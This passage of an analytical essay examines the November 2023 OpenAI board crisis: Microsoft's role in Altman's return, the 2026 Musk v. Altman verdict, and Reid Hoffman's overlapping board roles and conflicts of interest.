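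Her remark follows from OpenAI's founding documents, though it sounded reckless to people whose jobs were at stake. The mission was to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity, and nobody had promised that the company would always survive. The agreements with investors let the directors put the mission before the company's survival, and that power would mean nothing if they could never use it.

November 2023 may not have been such a case. By WilmerHale's account, the directors did not fire Altman out of concern that a product was dangerous. Letting the company collapse would also have sent many of its researchers to Microsoft, and it is hard to see how that would have served the mission.

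In the end the directors seem to have agreed. The AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that by giving way once almost everybody was threatening to leave, they showed that they did want to keep the company alive. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley still stood by the firing in May 2024. They could consistently hold that Altman's conduct justified removing him, but not destroying OpenAI to keep him out.

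In his reply to Toner's interview, Taylor stressed that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. A mission-driven board has to take that seriously, because it can't pursue the mission without researchers. But if a staff revolt reverses a firing whether or not the chief executive misled the board, the board can only fire chief executives whom the staff don't mind losing. The fear of retaliation that Toner described may also have kept some employees from opposing Altman's return.

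### What the 2026 verdict decided

A jury heard much of this testimony in Musk v. Altman, in which Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

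Even a verdict on the merits would not have settled who was right about the firing. Musk's case was about turning a charity's work into private profit, and he could have won or lost it whether or not Altman had been honest with the board. The firing came up largely because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described. The cutoff dates for the claims fell in 2021 and 2022, according to devtake (2026), so the issue that decided the case concerned events more than a year before the board acted.

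Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

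## Hoffman on nonprofit control and Microsoft's role

Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, also discussed the company in his LiveWIRED remarks. Newsio's *Ex-OpenAI director Reid Hoffman says we still don’t ‘fully know’*, a repost of CNBC's coverage, reports his prediction that business schools will teach Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. He thought Nadella's attitude was probably "If it isn't broke, don't fix it." He called Nadella "a very high-integrity, genuine leader" who "would have hired everybody from OpenAI and then kept going" if he had no other option.

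The guess about Nadella's attitude was doubtful even then. Microsoft had already secured a non-voting seat at OpenAI's board meetings, so it evidently thought something needed fixing. Adam Selipsky, who ran Amazon's competing cloud business, had told a conference the week before that the crisis showed why customers would not want a cloud company tied to a single provider of AI models.

### What the job offer did to the board's bargaining position

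The nonprofit board had strong formal powers. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Fortune (2023) that week, observed that the board had all the governance rights while the investors had the money. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter acknowledged in Musk v. Altman that the company had held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, according to GeekWire. But the directors did not need Microsoft's consent to fire Altman.

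The directors were weak because they had hardly any staff of their own. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, The Next Web reported. The people who built the models worked for the capped-profit company, and the board's power depended on those employees having no better place to work.

Someone who quit OpenAI alone would have left behind colleagues, computing power and perhaps valuable shares. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone meant that colleagues could stay together. Microsoft had built OpenAI's supercomputers, so it could also supply the computing power, and Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial shows that it held a licence to OpenAI's technology. A team that moved there might have resumed work close to where it had stopped.

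Employees' shares were harder to replace. In messages that Heath described, Lightcap estimated that paying for them would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Even the lower figure was nearly twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI. The messages show that the two sides discussed a price, but not that Microsoft agreed to pay it.

The offer left the directors needing an agreement much more than Altman did. If talks had broken down, they would have been in charge of a company with few people in it, while Altman would have had most of his team anyway. Without the offer, the directors would still have had a working laboratory and a new chief executive, and Altman would have had to raise money and recruit from scratch.

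The directors still had some leverage, because nobody could force them to resign and Microsoft, with billions of dollars invested in OpenAI, had reason to prefer a settlement to hiring the company's staff en masse. That may help explain why Altman accepted an investigation and returned without his board seat.

Hoffman described the offer as a last resort, which fits those costs. He meant to praise Nadella's sincerity, but a sincere offer put more pressure on the board than a bluff would have. If Nadella really would have hired everyone, the employees could seriously threaten to leave, and the directors had to believe them.

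### Hoffman as go-between

Nadella called Hoffman minutes after the board announced the firing, according to The Information, which cited a person familiar with the exchange. Nadella wanted to know whether Hoffman could explain the decision better than the board's statement had. The article credited Hoffman with calming nerves at Microsoft. It described him as an informal emissary between Microsoft and OpenAI at critical moments, but one with limited influence.

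Hoffman has confirmed the general role. In June 2026 he told Pioneers of AI that "facilitating conversations of trust between OpenAI and Microsoft" had been one of the highlights of his time as a Microsoft director. He did not mention the call, so that detail still comes only from an unnamed source.

Hoffman had been in touch with Altman but not with the directors, so he could have connected Nadella with Altman but not with the nonprofit board. He probably could not have answered Nadella's question, since he said the announcement had puzzled him too. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement.

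On Sunday, 19 November, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed his "best understanding" of events to five colleagues, including Nadella and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, but not Hoffman. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) published the email from the court record. Scott thought Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with "his boss, Sam" over a variety of issues.

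Scott's wording makes the firing sound like an employee's quarrel with his manager. Sutskever was that employee, but he also sat on the board, which Altman answered to.

### Microsoft and the choice of a new board

On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible OpenAI directors in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Hoffman was not in the thread. GeekWire reported the candidates' names after the thread, a trial exhibit, was unredacted in May 2026. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

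By evening Altman had proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could live with it. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The old directors did still have to agree to any settlement, and Smith's objection did not keep Summers out. But besides asking for names, Altman asked whether Microsoft could live with the result. Microsoft, an investor with no formal say in who sat on the charity's board, was giving its opinion on who should, and rejecting people with ties to its competitors.

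Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella had suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up", and he called the old board's handling of the firing "amateur city". Hoffman later made a similar criticism of the directors' inexperience.

Microsoft then took the more modest step of getting an observer seat on OpenAI's board. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive, held the role from November 2023 to July 2024, according to Gizmodo. She could attend meetings, which gave Microsoft a better chance of hearing about another crisis in advance, but she could not vote, so Microsoft had no power to stop one.

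Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, reported that Microsoft wrote it was giving up its observer role on OpenAI's board because it had seen "significant progress from the newly formed board" and no longer thought an observer necessary. Microsoft also had another reason to leave, since regulators in Europe and the United States had been questioning its influence over OpenAI.

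Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry on 8 December 2023, three days after Hoffman's LiveWIRED remarks, citing Microsoft's "potentially important role" in Altman's return. According to the CMA's *Full text decision*, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA examined whether that influence had grown into actual control. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not fully control it, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

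That conclusion fits the events of November 2023. Microsoft learned that the board was firing Altman only shortly before everyone else did and could not stop it, but within a few days Microsoft had made the decision very hard to sustain.

### Hoffman on a charity governing an AI company

Hoffman has said little in public about whether a charity should control a company like OpenAI, but one early sign of his attitude is that he invested in its new for-profit entity and joined the nonprofit's board. In March 2018 Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had paid to gather AI talent in an open project so that it could become "a closed, for-profit thing". Scott said at the trial that the donor he had in mind was his friend Hoffman, GeekWire reported. Later in 2018 Scott learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was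 making the investment and joining the board.

Hoffman, the donor Scott expected to object to the change, was helping to pay for it. His investment does not show that he thought nonprofit control was unimportant, because the nonprofit would still control the company he invested in.

*My five years on the OpenAI board* (Hoffman, 2023), his farewell post of March 2023, opened with the long history of AI and Greylock's record of investing in it, and the passages that the press quoted dealt with conflicts of interest. Most of the post was not about nonprofit control or Microsoft. In a 2024 interview on 20VC, Hoffman praised Nadella for being willing to "put a billion dollars into a 501(c)(3)", the American tax code's term for a charity. He thought most chief executives of public companies would never have made that investment. Microsoft had actually put the money into the capped-profit company,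 and had a right to up to 20 times its first investment. But the remark shows that Hoffman saw the charity's control as a risk for an investor, and admired Nadella for accepting it.

Hoffman gave his fullest answer in January 2025, when Goldman (2025) asked him about OpenAI's efforts to become a for-profit in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*. He said the founders chose a nonprofit because the mission was to benefit humanity as much as possible. He said OpenAI then found that it needed more capital than philanthropists would give, and made a series of "micro pivots": first a commercial deal, then a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit, and now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. He thought OpenAI was doing its best at each step to keep its governance centred on the mission.

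As Hoffman understood the plan at that point, the nonprofit would receive a large block of shares and the company would become more independent of it. This would make raising money easier. With hindsight, he said, "we would have started OpenAI as for-profit", which would have been far simpler.

Goldman raised Mark Zuckerberg's objection, made to California's attorney general, that other companies could start as nonprofits, enjoy the benefits and convert later. Hoffman replied that nobody would choose this route, given the "tens of thousands of hours of difficulties" it had caused. He argued that the only real structural advantage was tax, and that OpenAI was making losses and had never paid any tax.

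Hoffman is probably right that few founders would want to repeat the experience. But Scott mentioned two advantages besides tax in his email: donors' money and the ability to gather talented researchers around an open project. The nonprofit structure also let the directors dismiss the chief executive for the sake of the mission. Hoffman did not discuss that power, although the board had used it fourteen months earlier. He was asked about raising capital and converting to a for-profit, so the omission does not show that he would have abolished it.

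OpenAI did not carry out the plan in the form Hoffman described. After a backlash, it announced that the nonprofit would stay "in control". 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* examined this change. The restructuring that followed in 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with a minority stake in the public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and Nadella testified that this was more than the foundation held. The deal also removed the limit on Microsoft's returns and extended its rights to cover technology developed after OpenAI reaches AGI.

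A minority shareholder can control a company if it has the right to appoint the directors, so the size of the foundation's stake doesn't determine whether it could fire a chief executive today. Removing the cap on investors' returns is a clearer loss for the foundation, which was entitled to everything above the cap under the 2019 structure. Hoffman commented in January 2025, too early to judge either change.

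Hoffman also had an interest in the outcome. His spokesperson told Goldman that his foundation had invested in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and that any gains would support his philanthropy. He would not profit personally, but a conversion that made the shares more valuable would help causes he had chosen.

### Could a Microsoft director judge the crisis fairly?

Eleven days after LiveWIRED, Meyer reported on governance experts' objections to Hoffman's overlapping roles. Nell Minow, of ValueEdge Advisors, thought directors in his position should decide which company came first and give up the other seat. She argued that leaving the room for particular votes would not be enough, because AI affected every part of a company's operations and strategy. Besides Inflection, Hoffman was on the board of Tome, whose presentation tool competed with Microsoft's PowerPoint. He did not comment for the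 article.

The experts were talking about Microsoft and its competitors, but their point also applies to Hoffman's opinion of the firing. As a Microsoft director, he had a duty to a company with billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI's survival. He was praising both the outcome Microsoft had worked for and the chief executive he was supposed to oversee. An audience could not expect him to say on stage that Nadella had put too much pressure on a charity's board.

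Hoffman had conflicting interests, though. Inflection might well have gained if OpenAI had collapsed, because customers and researchers would have been looking for alternatives. Hoffman welcomed the reinstatement despite that interest.

Inflection became a more direct problem in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff and agreed to a licensing deal reportedly worth $650 million, according to GeekWire (2026). Hoffman told Goldman that Inflection had concluded startups like it could not keep training very large models, so the people who wanted to continue "should go with Microsoft". At the time of the deal, Hoffman was on Microsoft's board and was also a co-founder of Inflection. Three months earlier, Douglas Chia had warned in Meyer's article that this kind of overlap invites lawsuits when the larger company buys the smaller one. Under the usual practice Chia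 described, Hoffman should have stayed out of Microsoft's decision, but it is unclear whether he did.

Musk added Hoffman as a defendant and argued that his earlier service on the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft at the same time broke section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law against competitors sharing directors. Meyer had written that the law did not apply to startups such as OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the claim was moot because Hoffman had left its board. According to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025), the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission told the court in January 2025 that a resignation alone does not end such a claim, but they took no position on the facts. The 2026 jury considered Musk's charity claims, not this one.

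The case for Hoffman is that his ties made him valuable. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies often invite directors with such ties because they know so much about the industry. A company has to decide whether avoiding the risk is worth losing that knowledge, and whether it trusts the person not to misuse what he learns. OpenAI had benefited from Hoffman's knowledge and contacts. In private messages in 2022, Altman credited Hoffman with helping to secure the first Microsoft deal, and Nadella apparently thought of Hoffman first when he wanted an explanation.

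This is a good argument for using Hoffman as a go-between, though it gives little reason to treat him as a neutral judge. A partial go-between can be useful if both sides know his interests and trust him to pass on messages accurately. Altman and Nadella trusted Hoffman in that way. The four directors who fired Altman turned to Taylor, but nothing Hoffman has said suggests that they also turned to him.

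### Leaving Microsoft's board

Hoffman told Microsoft on 2 June 2026 that he would not stand for re-election to its board, though he was to remain a director until the annual shareholder meeting later that year. He said he wanted to focus on Manas AI, the drug-discovery company he had co-founded. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026) quoted a video in which he recalled telling Nadella, "I think I need to get back to founder mode." On Pioneers of AI, he said that the company's software had begun proposing small molecules that its chemists found promising, and that he would rather spend his time as a founder than as "a governance person".

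Microsoft said in a regulatory filing that the decision did not result from any disagreement with management. GeekWire noted that a conservative shareholder group had opposed his re-election three years running, though shareholders re-elected him each time. It also noted renewed scrutiny of his past contacts with the financier Jeffrey Epstein, though nobody had accused him of wrongdoing in connection with them. GeekWire did not link either matter to his departure, and neither Hoffman nor Microsoft attributed the departure to OpenAI. Hoffman told Nadella that he would keep helping after he left, and said in the podcast that the two had discussed strategy by phone that same day.
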